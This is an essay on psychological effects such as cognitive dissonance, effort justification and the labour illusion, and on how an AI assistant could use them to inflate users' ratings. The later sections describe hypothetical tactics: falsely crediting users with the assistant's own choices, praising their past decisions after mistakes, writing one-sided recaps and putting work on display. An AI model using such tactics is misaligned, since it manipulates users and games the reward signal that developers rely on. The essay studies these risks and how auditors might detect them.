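# Psychological levers that could inflate users' retrospective evaluations of an AI assistant

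## What users judge when they look back, and what counts as inflating it

The companies behind AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude regularly ask users how well the assistant did. A retrospective evaluation is the judgment a user gives after a message, a session or a longer period of use. Developers use these judgments to compare versions of an assistant and, in some cases, to train the next one. They generally take higher scores to mean better help, which is not always right. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments in which people came to like something more because they had chosen it or gone through something unpleasant to get it, even though the thing itself had not changed. An assistant that triggers effects like these could get higher scores without giving better help.

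### What each question asks the user to remember

A rating's rated unit is the stretch of use it covers. The smallest common unit is a single message, which users of ChatGPT and Claude can mark with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This takes almost no memory because the answer is still on the screen, but the user often has to predict whether the answer will work. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for its consumer products, the company stores the entire conversation behind each click for up to five years and may train models on it. It also detaches the click from the user's identity and does not combine it with that user's other conversations, so nobody can tell from these records whether a user who liked an answer still liked it days later.

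Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are asked to rate a larger unit, the session, with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Their one answer has to cover what may be an hour or more of work, most of it scrolled out of sight. According to *Data usage*, a page of the tool's documentation, Anthropic records only the rating, may then ask separately for permission to look at the transcript, and does not train on either. Many session ratings therefore reach the company without a transcript to check them against.

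Surveys can cover a longer period still. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a beta feature for business customers that lets a company's administrators ask staff short questions about how they use Claude and read the aggregated answers. An employee asked about the past month has dozens of sessions to weigh. Hardly anyone can add up that many, so people tend to rely on what is easier to recall, such as the last few days or the one afternoon when everything went wrong.

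### Why a developer would want the later judgment

Asking users for a rating early would avoid the heavy reliance on memory in later judgments, but the results of help often arrive late. Code that runs today may break next week, and advice about a difficult talk with a manager proves good or bad only after the talk. An immediate thumbs-up mostly reflects how the answer looked.

After withdrawing a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few months later, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote about measuring usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". In the same post, OpenAI lists other things it watches, including whether users did what they came to do and whether they return daily, weekly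 or monthly.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It argues that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that Claude should not encourage reliance on itself when this does not serve the person. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is acceptable unless they have said they want to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

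The wording dates from January 2026. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it called it a living document and promised to keep an up-to-date version online. In late November 2026, the web version, *Claude's Constitution*, still had nearly the same preface as in January and no notice of a revision.

The endorsement that matters for scores is a user's stated approval, in a retrospective evaluation, of how they used or relied on the assistant. The constitution's standard, what a person "would endorse on reflection", is hypothetical and should not be read as a call for a survey. It concerns what the person would say after reflecting, presumably with the relevant facts in view, though Askell and colleagues do not specify how long the reflection should last or what the person should know. A user whom the assistant has just assured that their habits are healthy may endorse those habits on the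 spot and think differently a month later, after trying to work without it. A developer who measured only the spoken endorsement would record a success even though the written standard had not been met. The constitution comes close to this gap in the hope it states that people will "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off". A survey can measure whether people feel better off, but the surrounding argument about long-term interests concerns whether they are better off, which is harder to measure.

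### Four things behind one rating

Suppose a shop owner spends ninety minutes building a cash-flow spreadsheet with an assistant. The assistant gets two formulas wrong and fixes them, and the sheet works at the end. The owner rates the session four out of five. What could have raised the rating to five?

Better help could have raised the user's evaluation. Without the two errors, the session would have had a higher experienced value, meaning how good it was moment by moment. Or the sheet could have been built well enough to still work at the end of the quarter. These changes would have improved the experience or its results, which are what a developer hopes to measure.

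The owner's memory could also have changed while the session stayed the same. A five would have been more likely if the owner had forgotten the two errors, or if the assistant's closing message had focused on the finished sheet and left them out. Memory here includes how a person interprets what they recall. An owner who remembers both errors but now sees them as a useful lesson in checking formulas will rate the session differently from one who sees a wasted half hour. Much of the psychology relevant to assistants involves this kind of reinterpretation, and the people who do it are sincere.

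A rating of four out of five also depends on what the owner compares the experience with. An owner who expected to finish in twenty minutes will be harder to please than one who expected to pay an accountant, and the assistant can influence these expectations. If it says before starting work that spreadsheets like this usually take people a full day, ninety minutes will seem quick.

Finally, a rating depends on whether the user reports their judgment candidly. The owner may think "three" but click "four", perhaps because the assistant has been courteous and a low score feels rude, or because an employer will read the answers. Design can also lead users to give more positive feedback than they believe. The break reminder that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 appears during long sessions and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so users who accept the suggestion to stop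 have to click a compliment. OpenAI does not mention counting those clicks as ratings, and they would make poor ones, since a user might click out of gratitude or just to end the session.

A session survey gives developers a single number for all these ingredients, so when it rises, they can't tell which ones changed.

### The definition of a lever, and three cases that strain it

A lever is something the assistant does that raises a retrospective evaluation without a matching gain in the experience or its results. In the simplest case, the help stays the same and the assistant changes only the user's memory, standard of comparison or candour. The remark about spreadsheets taking a full day is an example, at least if it is false.

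Most real acts are mixed, so the definition needs a way to divide the credit. Suppose an act raises the average rating from R₀ to R₁, and also improves the session somewhat. Let G be the rise that this improvement would have produced by itself, with memory, standard and candour left alone. The part due to the lever is then

(R₁ − R₀) − G.

G is hard to measure in practice, but writing it down lets us distinguish the error of treating every pleasant thing an assistant does as manipulation from the error of fully excusing anything it does that is pleasant.

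A warm goodbye, for example, is pleasant to read, so adding one changes the experience itself. But it takes up only about ten seconds of the shop owner's 5,400-second session. Suppose it raises those ten seconds from a three to a five on a five-point scale of momentary pleasantness. The session's average then rises by 2 × 10 / 5,400, or about 0.004 points. If sessions with the goodbye are rated 0.2 points higher, its pleasantness accounts for about a fiftieth of the rise, and the psychological lever accounts for the rest. These figures are invented, but a gap like this is plausible given the peak-end rule, the finding that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one. People may also reasonably care more about how a session ends than about a random stretch in the middle. Counting the final ten seconds ten times as heavily raises the gain to about 0.04 points,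 which still leaves most of the rise unexplained.

The accurate recap is harder to classify. Suppose the shop owner has forgotten that the assistant also found a duplicated invoice early on, and the closing message mentions it. The owner's rating goes up because their memory of the session has changed, though the session itself has not, so the recap is a lever by the definition. Yet it would be odd to say that the score is now too high, since without the reminder the owner would have given one that was too low.

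A lever that raises a rating does not always inflate it. A rating is inflated when it is higher than the user would give with a full and accurate memory, an unchanged standard and no reason to misreport their opinion. Levers usually push ratings in that direction, but an accurate recap may correct a rating that was too low. Whether a recap inflates ratings depends on how it handles the assistant's failures. A recap that covers the duplicated invoice and the two broken formulas will raise some scores and lower others. If it lists only the successes, it can inflate scores even when every line is true. So can a policy of writing full recaps after good sessions and brief ones after bad sessions, which no one could detect from a single transcript. Even scrupulous recaps complicate comparisons between versions of an assistant. If one version writes recaps and its predecessor did not, part of any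 difference in their scores may come from users being better informed rather than better helped.

The third hard case is effort that teaches the user something. An assistant might make the owner work out each formula instead of supplying it. The session becomes slower and probably more irritating, but the owner later rates it highly. If the owner can now build such a sheet alone, that skill is a result of the session, and the higher rating may be deserved. If the owner cannot, the higher rating needs another explanation, such as a reluctance to think the extra work was wasted. Asking owners is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because both may say they learned a lot. Testing what they can do unaided a week later gives better evidence. Even users who did learn may not have wanted to. The person in the constitution's example who just needed the code could fairly complain about an hour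 of tuition, even if they learned from it.

### How ratings become training

To train on ratings, a developer gathers transcripts that users have scored and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores from the transcripts. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors. After enough examples, it can score millions of responses that no user has seen. The assistant then responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage similarly, using "reward signals" from several sources. Some signals concern correctness or safety, others concern whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the assistant responds.

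A reward model of this kind learns from the transcript and the score, with no access to the shop owner's afternoon or the state of the spreadsheet in three months. If sessions that end with a warm goodbye have scored 0.2 points higher, a good reward model will predict 0.2 points more for them, and training will favour warm goodbyes. This is a problem even though the prediction is correct. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on its training signal in a way its designers did not want, and using a lever is one way to do that. Other training signals can counteract this. For example, Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses in light of the constitution and can train on those rankings, which do not depend on how a user felt at the end of a session.

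Ratings can also shape an assistant without being used in training. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate version to a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If two candidates help users equally well but one also uses a psychological lever, that one will tend to look better in the test and is more likely to be released.

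Neither route requires the assistant to intend anything. Training strengthens whatever came before a high score, whether or not the model represents the user's memory or has any aim concerning it. An assistant may close warmly because the people whose writing it learned from do so, and ratings may then strengthen the habit. An auditor therefore can't rule out the use of a lever just because the model's written reasoning shows no scheme. The auditor should check whether the conduct appears in the transcripts, and whether scores rise with it when the help is the same.

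## Cognitive dissonance: defending a choice already made

Someone who has paid for a year's subscription to an assistant and then has a bad week with it holds two conflicting thoughts: "I chose this" and "it isn't much good". The social psychologist Leon Festinger published a theory of such conflicts in 1957. He called the discomfort they cause cognitive dissonance and expected people to try hard to get rid of it, including by changing their opinions.

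### Festinger's theory and the one-dollar lie

In cognitive dissonance theory, holding two thoughts is uncomfortable when one implies the opposite of the other. To relieve the discomfort, people can give up one of the thoughts, find extra reasons that make the two fit, or decide that the matter is trivial. They tend to change whatever is easiest to change. An action is hard to take back once the money is spent or other people have seen it, but an opinion can be changed easily and in private, so people often change their opinion.

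Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the amount of dissonance as depending on a ratio,

D / (D + C),

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did, and C is the weight of the thoughts that support it. Suppose the bad week with the assistant has a weight of 6. A user who bought it on a whim may have reasons worth only 2 on the other side, which gives 6/8, or 0.75. If an employer insisted on the purchase, that reason alone might be worth 18, and the ratio falls to 0.25. Nobody can measure these weights, but the ratio leads to a surprising prediction: the better a person's excuse for acting against their opinion, the less the opinion should change.

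To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over. He told some students that his usual helper was away, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant (really an undergraduate hired for the part) that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group got no such request. An interviewer who did not know which group each student belonged to then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students who got $20, and +1.35 among those who got $1.

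The researchers secretly taped the conversations, and independent raters found the $1 students no more persuasive than the $20 students, which is evidence against the idea that the $1 students talked themselves into liking the tasks by arguing harder. Still, the experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, leaving only 20 in each group. Some had grown suspicious, two had told the woman that the tasks were boring, and three had refused the job. Dropping people who resist leaves a more pliable group, and the control group lost nobody because it had nothing to resist.

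In a step directly relevant to assistants, the experimenter told every student just before the interview that he hoped they had enjoyed the tasks and that most people found them quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith included these remarks to help students who wanted to persuade themselves that the tasks were enjoyable. The control group heard the same remarks and still rated the tasks negatively.

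### Liking what one has chosen

The free-choice experiments are closer to a customer's situation. In the design Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance would explain this, because the chosen item's faults and the rejected item's attractions both conflict with the decision.

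Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the gap between ratings can widen even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman rates two mugs at 6 each, but her real liking is 6.5 for the blue one and 5.5 for the green one. She will probably choose the blue one. When she rates them again, her answers will scatter around 6.5 and 5.5, so the blue mug will on average be rated one point higher. Her choice reflected a preference that didn't show in her first ratings, and the experimenter mistakes this for a change in her liking.

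The objection is a fair warning, but it does not explain the whole effect. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, though it can be rescued in a particular case. They also pointed to blind-choice experiments, in which the ratings still moved apart even though people couldn't see what they were choosing and so couldn't be following an existing preference. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled the studies whose designs avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change people's preferences.

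People may even defend a choice they only believe they made. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the faces so that people believed they had chosen the one they rejected. When the same pair came up again, people picked the rejected face more often than before and rated it as more attractive.

### Thirty-nine laboratories test the role of choice

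After 1959 most researchers stopped varying the payment and instead varied how much choice participants felt they had. In induced compliance studies, students write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to start. A student who felt free to refuse has no excuse for what they wrote, so their opinion should shift more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran by far the largest test of this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modeled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had ten students in each group and reported a very large effect. Reviewers approved the new design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

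In nearly all the laboratories, the essay had to argue for higher tuition fees at the student's own university, supposedly for a committee that would decide the matter. Some students wrote it after being reminded that taking part was voluntary, and others were simply told to write it. A comparison group was also reminded that taking part was voluntary, but suggested topics for future committees instead. Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise in a survey at least a week earlier. The averages were as follows.

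| What students wrote | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against own opinion, reminded of freedom | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Essay against own opinion, told to write it | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of freedom | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Support for the policy differed by −0.03 standard deviations between the two groups that argued for it (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any effect was probably tiny. Leaving out students who had ignored the essay instructions, as older studies usually did, did not change this result.

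Students who freely argued for the policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote on a neutral topic. The effect was small, and they still firmly opposed the policy, scoring 2.60 on a nine-point scale. The neutral group had also moved by about half a point since the earlier survey, so the essay accounts for only about half of the one-point change among those who wrote it.

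It is less clear that dissonance caused the shift. Students who argued against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, as the theory predicts. But among those reminded of their freedom, the students who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to explain if discomfort was pushing them towards it. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they had not designed the study to trace feelings, and students described theirs only after giving their opinion. A simpler possibility is that students found some persuasive arguments for a fee rise when they spent five minutes thinking of them. Daryl Bem's rival theory, that people infer their attitudes from what they have just done, would also explain the shift, but not the discomfort.

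### The argument over the result

The journal later published three commentaries and a reply. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have worked on dissonance for decades, pointed out that the students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Those students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, so similar results in the two groups would be expected. The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that pandemic masks and distancing, a nervous experimenter in one training video, the length of the essays and a short filler task before them had affected the results.

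In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Among students who had argued against their own opinion, only those who reported high freedom had moved towards the essay's position. Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann were less sympathetic to the original finding, noting that local conditions and inexperienced researchers rarely explain why classic results fail to replicate.

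In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) use earlier data to answer the point about the middle of the scale. In nine older studies, the students with supposedly little choice had felt even freer than those in the replication, and the researchers had still read their results as support for dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues also point out that the reanalysis only shows a correlation. A student with firm views on fees may feel less free to argue the other side and also be harder to persuade. Finally, they ask when dissonance could ever occur in real life if a few minutes on a filler task can abolish it. The same question applies to an assistant's users, who are usually in the middle of other work.

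The reply also reviews 104 earlier experiments of this type. Their median group size was 13.5 people, and none had more than 70 per group. A study needs about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the experiments was preregistered, meaning no researchers had publicly committed to an analysis in advance. Such a literature can contain many false positives because small studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished.

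The reanalysis leaves open whether feeling free matters for some people. But an assistant, like the experimenters, can't choose people who already feel free and can only say things to them. What the experimenters said made participants feel freer, by two points on a nine-point scale, but didn't change their opinions.

Sleegers and colleagues accept that their results don't refute the theory, because they tested only one way of producing dissonance. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the essay's effect "tends to support the core hypothesis". The free-choice results don't depend on this design. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues recommend that researchers use newer designs, such as studies of people who care about animals and eat meat, which have already held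 up in a registered replication.

### Putting more into one's own decision

Psychologists have also used dissonance to explain escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw found that people put the most money into a company division when they had picked it themselves and it had then done badly, as if to prove they had been right.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 400 people. Participants either chose which of two divisions of an imaginary company should get $10 million or learned that another manager had chosen. They then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. People who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division 0.41 standard deviations more the second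 time than people who hadn't, whether it had done well or badly. The extra was about $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If people were defending a mistake, the extra should have been larger after bad results.

Chen and Risen's warning also applies here. People who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, and may simply have continued to think so. In another replication, about a bet on whether a bus would come on time, Dhanda and colleagues failed to reproduce the original effect of responsibility. Being responsible for a decision may make people somewhat more likely to stay with it, but these results give little reason to think that failure makes them more committed to it.

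### How an assistant could press on a past decision

A translator might cancel a rival service, pay for a year of an assistant and spend several evenings moving her glossaries across. If the assistant mixes up two clients' terminology in the third week and she has to fix the errors, she may be reluctant to tell a survey that the session went badly, because that would reflect on her decision to switch. The effort she put into switching can also be a source of dissonance.

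The assistant has not yet done anything to influence her rating, so there is no lever. Dissonance could still make paying customers give higher scores than people on a free plan. But people who pay for an assistant probably liked it better to begin with, so a developer can't tell from the difference in scores alone whether paying changed anyone's opinion.

Dissonance becomes a lever when the assistant draws attention to her decision. After the mix-up, it might tell her that moving her work over was a well-considered choice. It might add that most people who switch are glad they did, much as the Stanford experimenter claimed about his peg task. It could also credit her with its own decisions, by referring to "the structure you chose" when it proposed the structure and she typed "ok". The face-swapping experiment suggests that this could work even though the credit is false.

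The assistant could also ask the translator why she switched. This is the move closest to what held up in the 39-laboratory replication, where producing arguments shifted opinions but reminding people that they were free to choose did not. The comparison is loose, because the students wrote about a policy for several minutes and the translator might type half a line. The reminders in the replication also came before people acted, so the results do not settle what a reminder does afterwards. No experiment described here measured ratings of an assistant, so the case for this lever rests on analogy.

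Honest assistants often have to talk about users' decisions too. "You chose the per-word rate on Tuesday, so I used it in the quote. Do you want to keep it?" reminds the translator that the decision was hers, but she needs that information, and the question lets her change her mind. Telling users before an irreversible step that the choice is theirs protects their freedom to refuse. Suspicious reminders tend to come when no decision is pending. They praise the user's choice, leave out its drawbacks and don't mention that she could still reverse it.

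An auditor could collect every remark about a user's past choices and check whether the user really made those choices and whether the remark served the task. The auditor could also check whether such remarks become more common after the assistant's mistakes or just before a survey. Mistakes give an assistant good reason to go back over earlier decisions, so frequency alone proves little. It is more concerning if the remarks after mistakes mostly defend those decisions instead of reconsidering them.

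### When dissonance works against the assistant

Users can relieve dissonance in ways other than thinking better of the assistant, and may find one of those easier. Someone who followed an assistant's bad tax advice can excuse the choice by saying the assistant told them to. Like the $20 in the Stanford experiment, this explains why they acted, so they don't need to think well of the result and can give the lowest rating without discomfort. An assistant that replies "the final decision was yours" challenges this excuse, which in theory should push the user towards defending the decision, but many people would probably hear the reply as dodging blame and lower their rating further.

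Users can also decide that the matter wasn't important, for example because the tone was off only in a newsletter. This relieves the discomfort without improving their opinion of the assistant, and they may skip the survey. Sleegers and colleagues complain that the theory is hard to refute because people can reduce dissonance in so many ways, and applying it to ratings raises the same problem. Whether a user gives a higher score, a lower score or none, someone can attribute the result to dissonance afterwards. A useful test has to state in advance which users should give higher ratings, and after which remarks.

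Finally, unhappy users can leave instead of changing their opinion of the assistant. Festinger's reasoning assumes that the action is harder to change than the opinion. That is plausible for someone who has moved a whole business to the assistant, but much less so for someone on a monthly plan who can easily cancel. Departures can also raise the average score. Suppose 60 of 100 users rate an assistant 4 and 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If half of the unhappy users cancel, the average among those who remain is 3.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant is no better.

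## Effort justification: valuing what was hard to get

Dissonance theory predicts that the translator may think better of the assistant because she spent evenings moving her glossaries. This is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. If users do this, an assistant could in principle earn higher ratings by making its help harder to get.

### The embarrassment test

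People who went through a harsh initiation often love their club, but that may be because only keen people put up with the initiation. To avoid this problem, Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, randomly assigned 63 college women to three conditions, with 21 in each. Each woman believed she was joining an existing discussion group on the psychology of sex, whose members talked over an intercom from separate rooms. In the severe condition, she first had to read 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages aloud to the male experimenter, supposedly to show that she wouldn't be too embarrassed to take part. In the mild condition, she read five tamer words, such as "virgin" and "petting". Women in the control condition joined without a test.

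All the women then heard the same recording, in which three students discussed the sexual behaviour of animals. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, with mumbling, contradictions and unfinished sentences. The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average totals were as follows.

| Initiation | Discussion (maximum 135) | Members (maximum 120) | Total (maximum 255) |
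|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 |
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 |

Women in the severe condition rated the same recording about 24 points higher than those in the mild condition, or 1.4 points per scale. This is a fairly large effect, about 0.7 standard deviations, but groups of 21 are too small to estimate its size precisely. The control group's two part scores add up to 170.1, which doesn't match the printed total, so one of the three figures must be wrong, but the error is too small to matter.

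The mild test made no detectable difference. Aronson and Mills thought an initiation had to be unpleasant enough that people couldn't dismiss it. If so, one unnecessary question would do little to raise users' ratings of an assistant, though an hour of shared debugging might do more.

### Shocks, subtraction and student societies

The sexual passages might have aroused the women or made them more curious about the group, and the dull discussion might have come as a relief. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The Effects of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tried to rule out these other explanations by replacing the passages with electric shocks. According to the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015), some students believed the shocks were part of a screening test for a discussion club, while others thought they were just part of a psychology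 experiment. Everyone then heard a worthless recorded discussion about cheating in college. Stronger shocks led to higher ratings only among the students who thought they had taken them to get into the club. Telling students that they had passed the test lowered their ratings, so pride in passing doesn't explain the result.

Later researchers had more trouble finding the effect. *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes*, a 1974 experiment, found it in women but not in men. Kamau (2012), in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward for completing it. The severe initiation didn't make people identify more with the group, and ratings of the discussion showed no reliable differences. The reward strengthened identification after the mild initiation but made no difference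 after the severe one. Dissonance theory would have predicted that the reward would weaken identification after the severe initiation, because it gives people another reason for going through with it, as the $20 did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment.

The British Psychological Society's article dismisses Kamau's result because the initiation consisted of subtraction problems, which are nothing like a real initiation ceremony. That objection is fair for fraternities, but an assistant's users are far more likely to put up with tedious mental work than with electric shocks, so the subtraction study may be more relevant to their ratings.

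Real initiations give the theory little support either. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One made them dig ditches at a campsite for about a week on little food and sleep, then attend evenings where senior members might humiliate them. The other ran a looser camp where newcomers kept their own clothes and could drink. Shortly before full membership, two samples of 46 from the harsh organisation rated their liking for the group at 3.96 and 4.16 out of 5, and the 46 newcomers to the mild one rated theirs at 4.12. Liking was lower among newcomers in a lower mood and higher among those who chatted and joked more with the others.

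The two organisations also differed in size, politics and whether they admitted men, as Lodewijkx and Syroit acknowledge. Still, keen people should be more willing to join a harsh organisation, and ten women left its camp in the first week. Both should have raised the average liking among those who stayed, so the lack of a difference is more striking. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and also found little support for the idea.

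One possible explanation for the difference from the laboratory results is that the Dutch newcomers mostly liked what they got. Aronson and Mills deliberately gave their participants something disappointing, and people who aren't disappointed have little to justify. If that is right, effort should inflate ratings of an assistant mainly when its help was poor.

### Relief, and the habit of trusting what is hard to get

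People may like what follows an ordeal for reasons other than dissonance. In Zentall (2013), *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, pigeons had to peck a white key either once or 20 times before a choice of coloured keys appeared. One colour led to food after a single peck, and a different colour led to the same food after 20. When later given a choice between these two colours, the pigeons picked the 20-peck colour 69.3% of the time. Zentall doubts that pigeons justify their work to themselves. He suggests a contrast effect, in which food is a bigger improvement after more pecking because pecking is unpleasant. Other experimenters have failed to find this effect, and he treats their results as clues to its limits.

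He also points out that groups that are hard to join are often better. People may apply this as a rule of thumb, sometimes wrongly, even when they have no discomfort to relieve.

Simple contrast doesn't easily explain Gerard and Mathewson's experiment, since the end of the shocks should have been equally welcome to students who weren't trying to join a club. But it fits some sessions with an assistant well. Someone who gets a working formula after forty minutes of error messages may be more pleased with it than someone who got it at once. Contrast should have this effect even if an employer ordered the work, provided the success comes soon after the struggle, whereas dissonance requires people to feel they took on the effort willingly and for the sake of the result. The rule of thumb should matter most to users who can't judge the quality for themselves, such as someone with no legal training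 reading a contract.

In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect in the brain's response to winning money. They gave 82 people an easy or hard task with numbers and handed out small wins and losses almost at random. The response was the same size in both groups. Within the hard group, people who found the task more difficult had a stronger response, which Harmon-Jones and colleagues count as partial support for dissonance. However, those people had also made more mistakes, so their response may have been stronger because winning surprised them more.

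### Therapy and flat-pack furniture

Psychotherapy is closer to what assistants do, because a client puts in work and then judges the help. Joel Cooper and Danny Axsom suspected that part of therapy's benefit comes from the client's effort, whatever the technique. In a 1980 experiment, Cooper gave people who feared snakes either an established therapy or strenuous exercise presented as therapy. Those who felt they had freely chosen to take part could go closer to a snake afterwards, even if they had only exercised. In 1985 Axsom and Cooper gave overweight women a sham treatment of mental tasks unrelated to weight. The women who did the harder tasks lost more weight, and the difference was still there months later.

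These experiments were small, as was normal for dissonance studies at the time, so they should be read cautiously. They also measured people's behaviour and body weight, whereas Aronson and Mills measured opinions. If effort helps people change, a client may be right to rate a demanding therapist highly. Likewise, a user who does better in a job interview after an assistant made them practise it three times may be right to rate the assistant highly.

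People also overvalue things they have made. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called this the IKEA effect in 2012, after the furniture that customers assemble at home. In their experiments, people who assembled plain storage boxes offered more for them than others offered for the same boxes ready-made. Participants valued their own clumsy origami almost as highly as other people valued experts' work. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish an item or had to take it apart.

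An assistant could use this by leaving a few easy parts of a document for the user to fill in. The user may then think better of the document, but the assistant might not get the credit, because people who feel they built something may rate the tool as merely adequate. The user's version may also suit them better in ways an outsider can't see. Asking other people to judge the finished document, as Norton and colleagues did with the origami, would at least show whether its general quality had improved.

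### Effort the user watches

Seeing the assistant work could also inflate users' evaluations, possibly through the effort heuristic, the habit of treating effort as a sign of quality. This differs from effort justification because the effort isn't the users' own. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people thought better of a poem if they believed it had taken 18 hours to write instead of 4, and preferred whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a 2023 project reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem, then got mixed results when it tried the poem again. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, even reports an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday creative work such as amateur drawings.

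Websites that display their work are a closer comparison. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for a trip on a simulated travel site that gave everyone the same flights, either at once or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares coming in. Those who saw this detail rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings. When other participants compared a site that took 60 seconds with one that answered instantly, 63% preferred the slow site when it displayed its work, compared with 23% when it didn't.

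Buell and Norton then varied the amount of work. The site searched either 3 or 36 sources and presented the same best fare. The display raised perceived value overall, while the number of sources had no detectable effect. The display added 0.69 points with 36 sources and 0.21 with 3, and the smaller increase could be chance. The experiment had 116 participants, too few to establish whether the amount of work matters or only its appearance.

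People who thought the site had worked harder also felt more grateful to the company, and those who felt more grateful valued the service more. Gratitude could raise a rating by improving a user's opinion or by making a low score feel unkind. But in a dating-site version of the experiment, showing the work made people unhappier when the match was unsuitable, according to the marketing site Agile Brand Guide's *labor illusion*.

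Letting customers see work being done can also improve the work. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay arranged for customers and food-service staff to see each other. Customers reported 17.3% higher quality, but orders also went through 13.2% faster, so part of the higher rating reflected better service.

### Streaming text and thinking time

Chatbots usually stream an answer, displaying it word by word as the model writes it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how this affects users' judgments in *Worth the Wait?*, using votes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site decided at random whether to generate a new answer or show the stored one all at once. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same wording won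 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

This is strong evidence that delivery changes ratings, because the site assigned delivery at random and the visitors were asking their own questions. It is weaker evidence for the effort heuristic. Visitors may have given credit for visible work, but they may also have found the text easier to follow at a readable pace. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

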